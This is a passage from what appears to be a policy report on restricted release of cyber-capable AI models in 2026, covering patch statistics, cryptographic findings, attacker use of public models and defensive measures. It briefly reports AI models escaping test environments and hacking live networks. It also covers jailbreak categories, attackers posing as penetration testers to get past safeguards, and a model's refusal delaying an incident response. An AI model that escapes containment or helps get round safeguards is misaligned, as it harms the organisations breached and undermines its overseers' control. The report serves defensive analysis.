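The share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled in just over five months, but the number without one nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the reports by November. The actual number of patches is probably somewhat higher, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

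The large number at the top of the table counts possible flaws, which the glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as distinct crashes or suspected vulnerabilities that the model produced, before anyone checked them. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these by November and confirmed 94.2% as real, including some that other people had already reported and some that the maintainers would not repair. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports to maintainers without this independent check. It also removed many duplicates in November, which made the number of reported flaws lower than in October.

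The severity of the flaws is less certain. In May, Anthropic reported on 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from outside firms, confirmed 90.6% as real but rated only 62.4% high or critical. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) later compared Claude's ratings with those of the maintainers. Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but the comparison uses Anthropic's published records.

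Those records were also inconsistent. When Garrity examined them, the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, but the detailed list behind it showed only 202. In 18 cases, the flaw had a patch before Anthropic reported it. In June, Schneier (2026) had complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic has since published details of flaws whose disclosure period has ended. It also publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding in advance, so outsiders can later check that nobody has altered the record.

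The maintainers do much of the remaining work. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used file-transfer program curl, received five findings from Mythos. According to Garrity, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability. Stenberg's project had to examine all five to tell them apart. Several maintainers told Anthropic in May that they were short of time, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Slower reporting would give them time to write good patches, but it would also leave unreported flaws in the software for longer.

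Anthropic's May figure of two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw probably understates repair time, because it covers only completed repairs, and maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported by then. All 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May had reached the usual 90-day disclosure deadline by 20 August, but about a week later the dashboard showed only 421 patches in total. Even allowing for duplicates and withdrawn reports, many flaws must have passed the deadline without a patch. Publishing their details on schedule would help attackers, but withholding them would leave users unaware that they should isolate the affected systems.

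Organisations with paid staff have fixed flaws faster than volunteer projects. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of Claude Security patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was already public. Anthropic explained that these companies were fixing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers. At least for this work, having people to make the repairs mattered more than having the strongest model.

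Installation is the hardest stage to measure. Anthropic's dashboard counts a flaw as patched when the maintainers release a repair, and Anthropic warns that this does not mean users have widely installed it. The number of patches is also growing. One release from Palo Alto Networks in the spring contained more than five times as many as usual, and the NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026) told organisations to expect a wave of repairs to problems that had built up over decades. If a hospital has three technicians and must test each patch before installing it, a larger number of patches can leave it exposed to each flaw for longer, even as the partners' repairs reduce the number of flaws in its software.

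### When the flaw is in shared cryptography

Most flaws affect one program, and its maker can repair them, but a weakness in cryptography can affect thousands of programs at once. Cryptography includes encryption, which keeps messages secret, and digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or published a program. Both depend on mathematical problems that attackers cannot solve in a reasonable time. If one of these problems proves easier than experts thought, every product that depends on it becomes less secure, and the only lasting repair is to replace the method everywhere.

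Claude's attack on HAWK shows how this can go well. NIST, the US standards institute, was considering HAWK as a post-quantum digital signature scheme, meant to withstand future quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack, found with Mythos Preview, that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The research took the model about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. The model also improved an attack on a shortened version of AES, a widely used encryption method.

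Neither result affected systems in use, so Anthropic could describe both openly. Anyone planning to use HAWK learned of its weakness at the same time, whether or not they had access to Mythos. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at this work, because the world is still moving to new methods and can test them before relying on them.

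Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, while testing unreleased models, separately found weaknesses in cryptography that people already use. The companies told the US government, and the findings became public in December. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of US national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods immediately. The same day, the NSA and two other US agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", and eight technology companies backed the call for faster upgrades. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the confusion that followed, in which cryptocurrencies fell sharply and even security experts struggled to judge the danger.

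Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed the findings in a joint statement on 5 December. They wrote that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, have always existed and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

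Few organisations know the details. Besides the two developers and the US government, Cloudflare has received a briefing, according to a post by its chief executive, Matthew Prince (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Britain's NCSC learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). EU governments worried that Washington was not giving them full information, according to a Politico report relayed by Зеркало.az (2026, *Европа опасается новых угроз кибербезопасности из-за недостатка информации из США*). European officials also fear having to rely on American intelligence agencies to judge the security of their own infrastructure (Clark and Roussi, 2026, *The US encryption push unnerves Europe’s cybersecurity apparatus*). As with Mythos,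 the EU has had to wait while large American companies and Britain learned more.

Everyone else has to guess which systems to replace first. Prince advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main families of older public-key cryptography, is at risk. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, inferred from the NSA's wording that the most common elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts believed, but that RSA might remain safe to use for a while. An organisation choosing which of the two to replace first would therefore get different advice from each man. Publishing the finding would settle the question but also help attackers. Even the vague warning gives them a clue, much as a patch does, because they now know there is something to find.

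The US government may also want more control over the research itself. According to press reports in early December, the NSA had asked the developers to pause their work on breaking encryption. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported on 8 December that the agency was disputing those reports. A day after the joint statement, Reuters reported that the NSA was considering strict conditions for cryptography research with AI, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Anthropic und OpenAI bestätigen Krypto-Funde*. Constantin (2026), in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, relays a claim from Axios that the developers had told the agency they could plausibly break encryption with more computing power. If that is right, officials had reason to worry about where the research might lead as well as what the companies might publish.

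Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, objects to slowing this research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use, particularly when defenders need time to respond. But she argues that people trust cryptography because experts have openly tried to break it for decades. She also argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few AI companies, and that a pause would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

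The joint statement cites Goldwasser with approval, and its account supports her view. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so a third could probably do the same. A pause would also delay the discovery of other weak methods, which organisations might be adopting now. Neither Goldwasser nor the developers are neutral, because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products and they want to continue their research.

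There is still a case for a pause. Each further result is something a thief could steal, and organisations need years to replace their cryptography. Goldwasser's argument is also weaker if an attack needs more computing power than most adversaries have, because a pause by the few companies that have enough could delay the attack considerably. Outsiders cannot settle this while the government and the developers keep the details secret.

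Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027, while the NCSC's timetable gives British organisations until the end of 2030 to move their highest-priority systems. Under the exposure formula, if a hostile government could use the weakness from the end of 2027, an organisation that finished on the British deadline would be exposed for three years. The NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, does not expect criminals to be able to use it, so the danger is mainly to organisations that interest foreign states.

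For encrypted data, the formula can also underestimate exposure. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later. Suppose a foreign intelligence service copied a ministry's encrypted messages in 2025 and learns to break the encryption in 2028. If the ministry changed its encryption in 2027, the formula gives an exposure of zero, but the service can still read the old messages because the change doesn't protect copies already taken. Governments, hospitals and others whose secrets must last for decades therefore have the most to lose from delay.

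### Who is most exposed, and who benefits without access

The following ranking orders groups by how long they are likely to be exposed to flaws in their software. It is a judgement based on the example and the evidence about repairs, since nobody has measured exposure across whole countries or industries.

| Rank | Group | Main source of exposure | Would access to a strong model help? |
|---|---|---|---|
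| 1 | Organisations that run software nobody maintains | Flaws that will never have a patch | Only to decide what to isolate or replace |
| 2 | Outsiders with much software of their own and few specialists, such as a regional bank or tax authority | Attackers may find the flaws before the owner can repair them | Yes, if they also get help with repairs |
| 3 | Hospitals, water companies and others that install patches slowly | Each new patch alerts attackers | A little |
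| 4 | Large outsiders with strong security teams, such as major European banks | Their own programs, until they have had time to examine them | Yes, probably more than any other group |
| 5 | Glasswing partners | Flaws they have found but not yet repaired | They already have it |
| 6 | People and small firms that rely on automatic updates | The short time before each update arrives | Hardly at all |

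The order of the second and third groups is debatable. The example gives 120 days for an outsider's own program and 48 days for a slow installation, but a hospital faces the shorter period again with every important patch, and attackers do not need a frontier model to exploit it. An attack on a hospital can also do more harm. In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare, and named hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

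A country's wealth and alliances only partly determine its place in this ranking. A shopkeeper in Nairobi whose phone updates itself may be less exposed than a Glasswing partner with hundreds of unrepaired flaws. Automatic updates also bring better cryptography. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and that people who use reputable services and devices with automatic updates will get it without doing anything.

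Many organisations without access benefit from the repairs to open-source software. Anthropic's published findings include flaws in Linux, in nginx, which runs many websites, and in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the world's internet traffic. They also include a serious flaw in DHIS2, a program that health ministries in many poorer countries use to manage their data. A ministry can install the corrected version without an Anthropic account or an agreement with the US government. Local security firms help such repairs reach more users. For example, the South Korean company AhnLab listed 16 affected products in *ProjectGlasswing Disclosure Vulnerability Security Update Advisory (Anthropic)* to show readers which ones to update.

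These benefits can take a long time to arrive. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used in billions of devices, that would let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. The library's maintainers have fixed the flaw. But when wolfSSL is built into a router or an industrial controller, the owner usually has to wait for the device's maker to include the new version in an update, which may never come for an old device.

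## Does limiting access make everyone safer?

Staged release, in which a developer gives a model to selected users before anyone else, keeps a useful tool from most of the world's defenders. Its supporters argue that those defenders are safer anyway. For that to be true, four things have to hold:

1. Selected defenders get the model before attackers have anything comparable.
2. They repair important flaws during this head start.
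3. The repairs reach people who do not have the model.
4. The restricted model does not leak to attackers.

### Testing the case for staged release

In 2026, selected defenders got a head start of roughly four to eight months over attackers using open-weight models. This gave them time to find unknown flaws before attackers could, but many attackers don't need unknown flaws. Microsoft's access to Mythos doesn't protect another company that has left an administrator's password in public code. In November, Britain's NCSC said of the AI-assisted attacks it was seeing that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel".

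Restricting access for another month helps only if someone uses the time to repair software. Repairs have been uneven, and by November most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects still had no known patch.

Outsiders do receive fixes to shared software, but they don't cover an organisation's own programs and can expose those who are slow to install the fixes.

The best evidence that restricted models have not leaked is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The hackers in these cases used the public Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, though one case of illicit distillation involved a model of that class. One Russian-speaking criminal group stole access keys from an AI vendor, then attacked about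 thirty AI companies in four days. It tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but all of them failed.

Anthropic can report only the misuse it notices, and it has a commercial interest in showing that its restrictions work. In June, Matthew Ferren, the former US defence strategist, mentioned unauthorised access. That access could still have happened if Anthropic's monitoring didn't flag anything the intruders did, or if they reached another company's model.

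Restricting access also does not stop a model from causing harm during a test. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports that in July an AI model found new vulnerabilities, escaped its test environment and broke into the live network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. UKTN's *NCSC concerned over ‘unsanctioned actions’ of frontier AI models* (2026) reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped testing conditions and hacked organisations. A test by Britain's AI Security Institute also reached outsiders in July, though the institute saw no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. Stricter customer vetting would not have prevented these incidents, because the people running the tests had legitimate access.

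### The case for wider access

Ferren made the opposing case in his article for the Council on Foreign Relations on 22 June, while Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were offline. After Mythos appeared, he wrote, the White House wanted American companies and agencies to repair as much software as possible before adversaries had similar models. Ferren shared this aim but thought the June restrictions wasted the time available. He argued that AI will favour defenders only if as many of them as possible have it, "even if malicious actors also gain access along the way".

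Ferren did not want developers to drop all controls. He called Project Glasswing a strong start and supported tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips. He worried that AI companies planning to go public would struggle to justify subsidising defenders, and wanted the US government to provide funding when that happened. He also wanted the government to help test neglected open-source projects and industrial control systems, and to set benchmarks so customers could compare AI security tools.

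He also argued that allies may choose a Chinese model if they cannot trust the United States to keep an American one available. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had reportedly warned other G7 leaders that the export ban showed the danger of relying on American models.

The number of defenders left out is a strong argument for wider access. Project Glasswing had about 200 members, at most about one in a thousand of the defenders Anthropic estimated would need such tools.

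The filtered public models do not fully make up for this. When Hugging Face discovered the July attack, its staff first asked a closed model for help. The model's safeguards, which did nothing to stop the attacker, made it refuse, and this delayed the response. The staff then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to help fend off the attack, as Forlini (2026) recounts in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*.

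Restriction also cannot keep the capability from attackers for long. When OpenAI launched its first trusted-access pilot in February, it predicted that many developers would soon offer models with strong cyber skills, including open-weight ones. On 22 June the security agencies of the Five Eyes countries warned that AI-powered attacks could be only months away, according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November supports both forecasts. If attackers will get the capability anyway, a competent bank that waits six months for access has that much less time to fix its systems.

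Ferren also pointed to the long history of openness in security. Anyone can examine open-source software, and many companies run bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report flaws. One honest person is enough to find and report a flaw, so having more people look usually leads to earlier repairs.

This history is weaker evidence for wide access than it first appears. Bug-bounty programmes and coordinated disclosure usually keep a flaw secret until a patch is ready, so even open security work includes a period of restriction. Openness also helps only if maintainers can keep up with the reports, and in May some were already asking Anthropic to send them more slowly.

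### What wide release gives attackers

Attackers can use a new model more freely than defenders can. If an attacker's AI agent makes a mistake, the attacker may lose a few dollars and try again. A hospital's agent could mistakenly shut down a working ward system, so staff have to supervise it. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, from September, makes the general point that defenders can't use AI the way attackers can. Martin's (2026) *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* reports that David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

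Releasing a model with safeguards is a compromise, and Fable 5 is the main example. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards good enough to release Mythos-level capabilities to everyone, and that it knew of no other developer that had. It released Fable 5 a week later. In the month before the launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards.

Anthropic classifies jailbreaks, or ways of getting around a model's safeguards, by how much they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the filter blocked only as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets help with a specific dangerous task, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of such tasks. According to Anthropic, nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 as of 30 June. The company deliberately made its filters strict and hopes that, as a result, most successful jailbreaks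 will give attackers little of value.

The misuse of older Claude models is a reason for caution. Those models had safeguards too, but spies and criminals used them in attacks on many organisations. Anthropic closed the accounts it found, but in several cases the hackers had already stolen data.

These are good reasons not to have released Mythos Preview without filters in April, but weaker reasons for making a large European bank wait until October to apply. The bank would have been a known customer under monitoring, and its access would not have made the model public. Ferren's argument is strongest for defenders like this bank, which developers can identify and which have the staff to make repairs.

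### Who gets to choose?

Staged release may lower total risk, but it lets a few private companies and one government decide who is protected first. A patient in Lisbon cannot vote in US elections and has no say in Anthropic's decisions, but may suffer if their hospital's supplier has to wait for access.

OpenAI raised a similar objection a week after Anthropic announced Glasswing. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) rejected the idea that anyone should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and promised clear, objective criteria, such as identity checks. But in November OpenAI chose a small group of customers to receive GPT-6 Cyber first.

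The US government's role makes the objection stronger. When the June export controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). American officials have good reason to put American interests first, but this means that the people who can cut off a foreign hospital's access have no duty to consider its patients.

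Some selection of who gets access is unavoidable while safeguards are imperfect and reviewers are few, and someone has to decide which applications to review first. A developer that released an unfiltered model to everyone would also be deciding for others, because organisations that cannot patch quickly would face better-equipped attackers without having agreed to the risk.

But a shortage of reviewers does not justify keeping criteria secret or refusing access without giving reasons or allowing an appeal. Ferren wanted decisions about restrictions to be transparent and consistent, and Anthropic has asked for a lasting, transparent process. Anthropic is also drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It would cover how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily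 someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. With such a scale, officials in June could have explained how much the Fable 5 bypass added to what attackers already had. But foreign hospitals and governments would still have no say unless the companies included them in writing and applying it.

### Which models attackers have used

Hackers were already using AI for much of their work in 2025. That autumn, Anthropic reported a cyber espionage campaign that it suspected was run by a state-sponsored group. Booz Allen Hamilton calls it the first large-scale cyber espionage campaign conducted almost entirely by AI. Anthropic later examined 832 of the accounts it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 and found that attackers were increasingly using AI in the later, more complex stages of an intrusion.

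In the autumn of 2026, much of the concern was about ARTEX, a program in which AI agents plan and carry out a network attack largely by themselves after the user describes a goal in ordinary language. ARTEX has no model of its own but can connect to Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Kimi and others. Its developer published it for free in the summer for authorised security testing and removed it on 8 October, after criminals had used it, but copies still circulate. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet, though some may belong to legitimate testers. On the copies that attackers controlled, the FBI most often found DeepSeek's Flash models, which are cheap and showed no noticeable safeguards when users described an attack as a penetration test.

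The FBI alert, which JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reproduces, describes two of the larger ARTEX cases. The table lists both cases alongside Anthropic's findings and a campaign that Forlini describes.

| When | Attacker, and how firmly identified | AI used | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between December 2025 and August 2026 | A Russian-speaking espionage group. Anthropic's attribution agrees with public reports linking it to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state group | Public Claude models | More than 20 organisations targeted, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe |
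| Between December 2025 and August 2026 | A Chinese-speaking espionage group, probably based in Changsha. Anthropic does not name a sponsor | Public Claude models | About 50 organisations targeted |
| Between December 2025 and August 2026 | Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group | Public Claude models, partly through stolen keys | Data from about 200 customers of one software provider, among other thefts |
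| Spring 2026 | One French-speaking political activist, not publicly named | Public Claude models, through stolen keys | About 140,000 records from one campaign platform |
| By November 2026 | Financially motivated attackers, not named by the FBI | ARTEX, model not named | Data on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial firms |
| By November 2026 | Chinese state-backed hackers, according to Microsoft | ARTEX, model not named | Attempted logins to more than 2,250 customer accounts after an attack on ConnectWise, an IT supplier |
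| From 25 September 2026 | One unidentified hacker | DeepSeek and Claude Code | More than 1,200 websites attacked and about 100 companies breached |

Every model identified in these cases was available to the public. The last campaign cost about $5,000 in model usage, or $50 per successful breach. One of the Chinese-speaking group's automated searches produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month. A public model can therefore be dangerous even if it is less skilled than Mythos at writing exploits.

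Claude appears often in the table partly because Anthropic monitors its customers and publishes what it finds. Nobody can monitor people who run an open-weight model on their own machines in the same way. The attributions also vary in strength, because a developer can see which model an account used and often what the user wanted, but rarely who was paying the user.

ARTEX was also reportedly behind an October attack on the European Commission, but people can be too quick to blame AI. In the days around the FBI's alert, failures hit Microsoft 365, American air traffic and several large banks. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found no evidence connecting these outages to ARTEX.

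### Did attacks rise after the wider releases?

AI-assisted attacks increased in the autumn. In July the NCSC had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack covering every stage of a real intrusion, according to SecurityWeek. On 24 November, three weeks after its chief executive warned of a rise in incidents, the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. On 5 December the FBI described automated campaigns against governments, police forces and critical infrastructure around the world. Constantin (2026) reports in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* that the bureau considers ARTEX just one example of the trend.

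Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July, about two months before the rise began, but it was probably not the main cause. Anthropic found no malicious cyber use of the model in July or August. The FBI found mostly Chinese models on the attackers' copies of ARTEX, and the NCSC blamed freely available attack software combined with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The timing also fits these explanations better, since ARTEX spread during the summer and Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 at the end of August.

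The evidence does not entirely rule out Fable 5. Anthropic's report stops in August, just before attacks increased. The hacker who began attacking websites on 25 September used Claude Code, a programming tool that can run several Claude models, including Fable 5. Forlini does not say which model the hacker used. Illegal resellers also make it harder to trace who is using a closed model.

Supporters of restriction can argue from this record that attackers relied on familiar weaknesses because they did not have Mythos, while critics can reply that the attackers did not need it. The NCSC believes that ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything it has seen, which suggests that restricting the strongest models has had little effect on the most common attacks so far. Restriction may have had more effect on rarer attacks that use unknown flaws, but defenders are most likely to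 miss those.

### How to tell whether restriction works

If a Glasswing partner repairs a flaw before anyone exploits it, nobody can observe the attack that the repair prevented. A month with no detected attacks may mean that the repairs worked, that attackers were not interested, or that they got in unnoticed. Detected attacks are also a biased sample. The new attack programs are noisy and so easy to detect, but the NCSC warns that later versions may be stealthier.

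Incident totals are also hard to interpret. Britain handled about four nationally significant incidents a week, a rate that stayed fairly steady between October 2025 and April 2026, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). A sharp rise would show that the situation had worsened, but it could have many causes, including a war or better reporting. The number of accounts a developer bans depends partly on how hard it looks for misuse.

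Simply comparing Glasswing partners with other companies would be misleading. Anthropic chose many large organisations with strong security teams, which would probably have fixed flaws faster than most even without Mythos. Attackers may also target these organisations more often.

A better test would measure how many flaws the head start allowed people to fix in time. Researchers could use Kimi K3.1 Pro to search April versions of programs for flaws that Mythos had already found. Suppose Mythos found 1,000 serious flaws and Kimi can find 400 of them. If most users had installed patches for 250 of those 400 before Kimi's weights came out, the other 150 were still open. Researchers would also have to estimate how many of those 250 flaws maintainers would have found without Mythos. Outsiders could begin with the repaired flaws for which Anthropic already publishes details, although measuring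 how many users have installed each patch would be difficult.

Anthropic's reviews for Red Team Access are running late, so some similar organisations will probably get access weeks or months apart because of the queue. Researchers could measure the harm caused by waiting by comparing how many serious flaws the earlier and later groups still have after six months and how many break-ins they have suffered. If the organisations that waited longer do no worse, the case for faster access is weaker than Ferren believes.

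### Total risk and the people left out

Limiting access can reduce the total number of attacks and still make some people less safe. Suppose an unrestricted release would lead to 500 serious break-ins at the companies a developer would have chosen for early access and 500 at other organisations. A staged release, which gives the chosen companies access first, might reduce break-ins at those companies to 100 but raise them to 600 elsewhere, because attackers turn to organisations that have not had the chance to examine their own programs. The total would fall from 1,000 to 700, but outsiders would suffer 100 more break-ins. If break-ins at outsiders fell to 400 instead, both groups would be safer. No public data shows which case is closer to reality.

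The answer also differs among outsiders. A hospital with three technicians could do little with Mythos, and a public release without filters would let attackers use the model against it immediately. The hospital is probably better off if the developer restricts the model and helps the hospital's suppliers fix vulnerabilities. A large European bank could use the model right away, so it loses more by waiting. It would be safest if it had access and anonymous users did not.

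Giving such a bank access need not raise total risk much. It creates another account that a thief could steal, but the bank can use it to repair its own systems and report flaws in shared software. Capable outsiders and the wider public can therefore both benefit when a developer gives more verified defenders access, as long as the developer can still check and monitor them properly.

The two goals conflict most sharply over countries that the United States regards as hostile. A Russian hospital would be safer if it could use a strong model to examine its systems. But if Russia's intelligence services could take over the hospital's account, giving the hospital access might endanger far more people in other countries. Even if refusing access lowers total risk, it leaves the hospital's patients less safe.

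## What can governments and firms do without access?

On 22 June 2026, the heads of six cyber security agencies in the Five Eyes countries warned business leaders that frontier AI would transform cyberattacks within months. In *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), the Five Eyes cyber security agencies asked leaders to take five actions, in this order:

1. Limit who and what can connect to each system, and isolate systems that don't need outside connections.
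2. Install patches faster.
3. Deal with old systems that their makers no longer support.
4. Strengthen logins and restrict who can use critical systems.
5. Test response plans, on the assumption that some attacks will succeed.

The agencies also recommended using AI to find flaws earlier, but none of the five actions requires a frontier model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were still offline when the agencies published the list.

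Britain's NCSC published newer advice on 1 December, the day AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest test network. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* is aimed at all organisations and, according to KBY Technologies, gives technical teams three priorities. They should start with systems connected to the internet, then take offline any old ones that nobody can scan, patch or monitor, and then strengthen everything else. The NCSC also considers any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date, so an organisation that previously accepted a weakness should reassess it.

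Both lists address internet connections before patches. A patch fixes one flaw, and only after someone has found it. Disconnecting a server from the internet can take an afternoon, and it stops strangers from reaching any of the server's flaws online, including those that only an attacker's AI model has found.

The advice rests more on the agencies' experience of real attacks than on controlled tests. The NCSC believes that good practice could have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it has seen. It also thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, particularly those that don't meet Cyber Essentials, a government-backed standard for basic security. The Astra models broke into AISI's test network despite good practice, but nobody was monitoring the network, and the NCSC expects that defenders could detect such an attack.

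### How the measures work

An organisation first needs an inventory of its systems and programs that records their versions, who is responsible for them and whether they can be reached from the internet. In *Are you ready for the patch wave*, the Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man puts this first because nobody can patch a system they don't know exists. New Zealand's NCSC, in *Frontier AI* (2026), also recommends a software bill of materials, which lists the components inside a program. When the maintainers of the wolfSSL cryptography library fix a flaw, a company with such lists can quickly find out which of its routers contain the library without having to ask every supplier.

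The next step is to close connections, but some systems must stay reachable because staff use them from home. The NCSC suggests putting many of these behind a login service or a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection that opens only after the user logs in. Outsiders can then reach only this gateway, which becomes the most valuable target. The Citrix flaws that attackers exploited this year were in such gateways, so an organisation has to patch and monitor its own more carefully than almost anything else.

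The NCSC now wants patches on internet-facing systems within hours, which few organisations can manage by hand. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, said in November that large suppliers were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. Martin reported that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in one month. The agency had earlier advised organisations to switch on automatic updates, even for the small computers built into other equipment, and to rank patches by risk where that is impossible (summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*). For example, a flaw that attackers are already using in a public website comes before a more severe one in a disconnected machine.

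Installing updates quickly is also risky, because criminals sometimes plant harmful code in them. New Zealand's NCSC points to Shai-Hulud, malicious software that compromised major open-source packages. An organisation could let operating systems and browsers update automatically, but have its programmers check new versions of open-source components before using them.

Separate networks limit how far an intruder can go. If a hospital's reception computers share a network with its X-ray machines, an attacker who breaks in at reception has a direct route to the machines. A firewall that allows only image transfers between them closes most other routes. Better logins also help. A passkey, for example, is stored on a person's device and works only on the genuine website, so a fake page can't capture it. Defenders can take these measures without knowing which flaw an attacker will use, although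 a flaw in the firewall or login system can still let the attacker through.

The owner of unsupported software has to replace it, pay someone to support it or isolate it. If an internet-facing system can't be scanned, patched or monitored, the NCSC tells its owner to assume, until the system is removed, that attackers may already be inside it.

Monitoring and recovery matter once an attacker gets in. The programs behind this autumn's AI-assisted attacks try so many things that they are easy to notice, but somebody has to read the alert and act on it. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, lists three defensive uses of AI: strengthening systems, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response. The NCSC does not yet consider autonomous defences mature enough to rely on, so a small team would be safer starting with a model that sorts alerts.

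Tested backups let an organisation rebuild after an attacker destroys or locks its data, whichever flaw the attacker used. Staff need to practise restoring them, because backups are often incomplete or take far longer to restore than expected. An attacker can delete backups reachable from the main network, so the organisation should keep at least one copy separate from it.

The times in this table are rough estimates for a small organisation.

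| Measure | Time to take effect | Does it help against unknown flaws? |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Days to weeks | Only by making the other measures possible |
| Fewer internet connections | Days | Yes, for the systems it disconnects |
| Faster patching | Days to weeks | No |
| Passkeys and limited permissions | Weeks | Partly, by limiting what an intruder can do |
| Separate networks | Weeks to months | Yes, by slowing an intruder's spread |
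| Replacing unsupported software | Months | Partly, because the new product will get patches |
| Monitoring | Weeks | Yes, if somebody responds in time |
| Tested backups | Weeks | Yes for lost data, but not for stolen data |

### Searching for flaws with other models

An organisation that writes its own software also has to find the flaws in it. Britain's government hackathons are evidence of what this takes. In *When AI Leaves the Lab*, the Government Cyber Coordination Centre reports that teams from nine public bodies made 407 findings in a month and spent £13,000 on model usage, or about £32 per finding, excluding staff time. Some of the findings were already known, and some were harmless because of other safeguards.

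The teams used models within a larger process rather than simply asking them whether a program was safe. One team passed each program through six stages, with AI agents checking and challenging the previous stage's work. In one case, an agent lowered a finding's severity after discovering a backup mechanism. A person checked every line before the team reported anything. Another team ran ordinary scanning tools first, then had a model follow up the results and look for ways to combine small weaknesses into a serious attack. A third turned its audit into written instructions that staff could reuse on hundreds of services.

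One serious flaw was in the automation around a major government service. An outsider could make the automated system run their commands by posting a specially written comment on a proposed code change. They might then have stolen the system's passwords and altered the service's code.

The Coordination Centre concluded that how a team used a model mattered more than which model it used. It cited AISI research showing that many frontier and near-frontier models scan code about equally well when the task is well designed. This is encouraging for organisations without Mythos, but it may not apply to every program. Mythos found far more flaws in Firefox than Anthropic's previous model did. Specialists have searched Firefox for years, so the remaining flaws are hard to find. A local authority's booking system has probably had much less scrutiny, so a weaker model can find many flaws there.

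Organisations without access to restricted models have four main substitutes.

| Option | Ability | Main cost | Who receives the code | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
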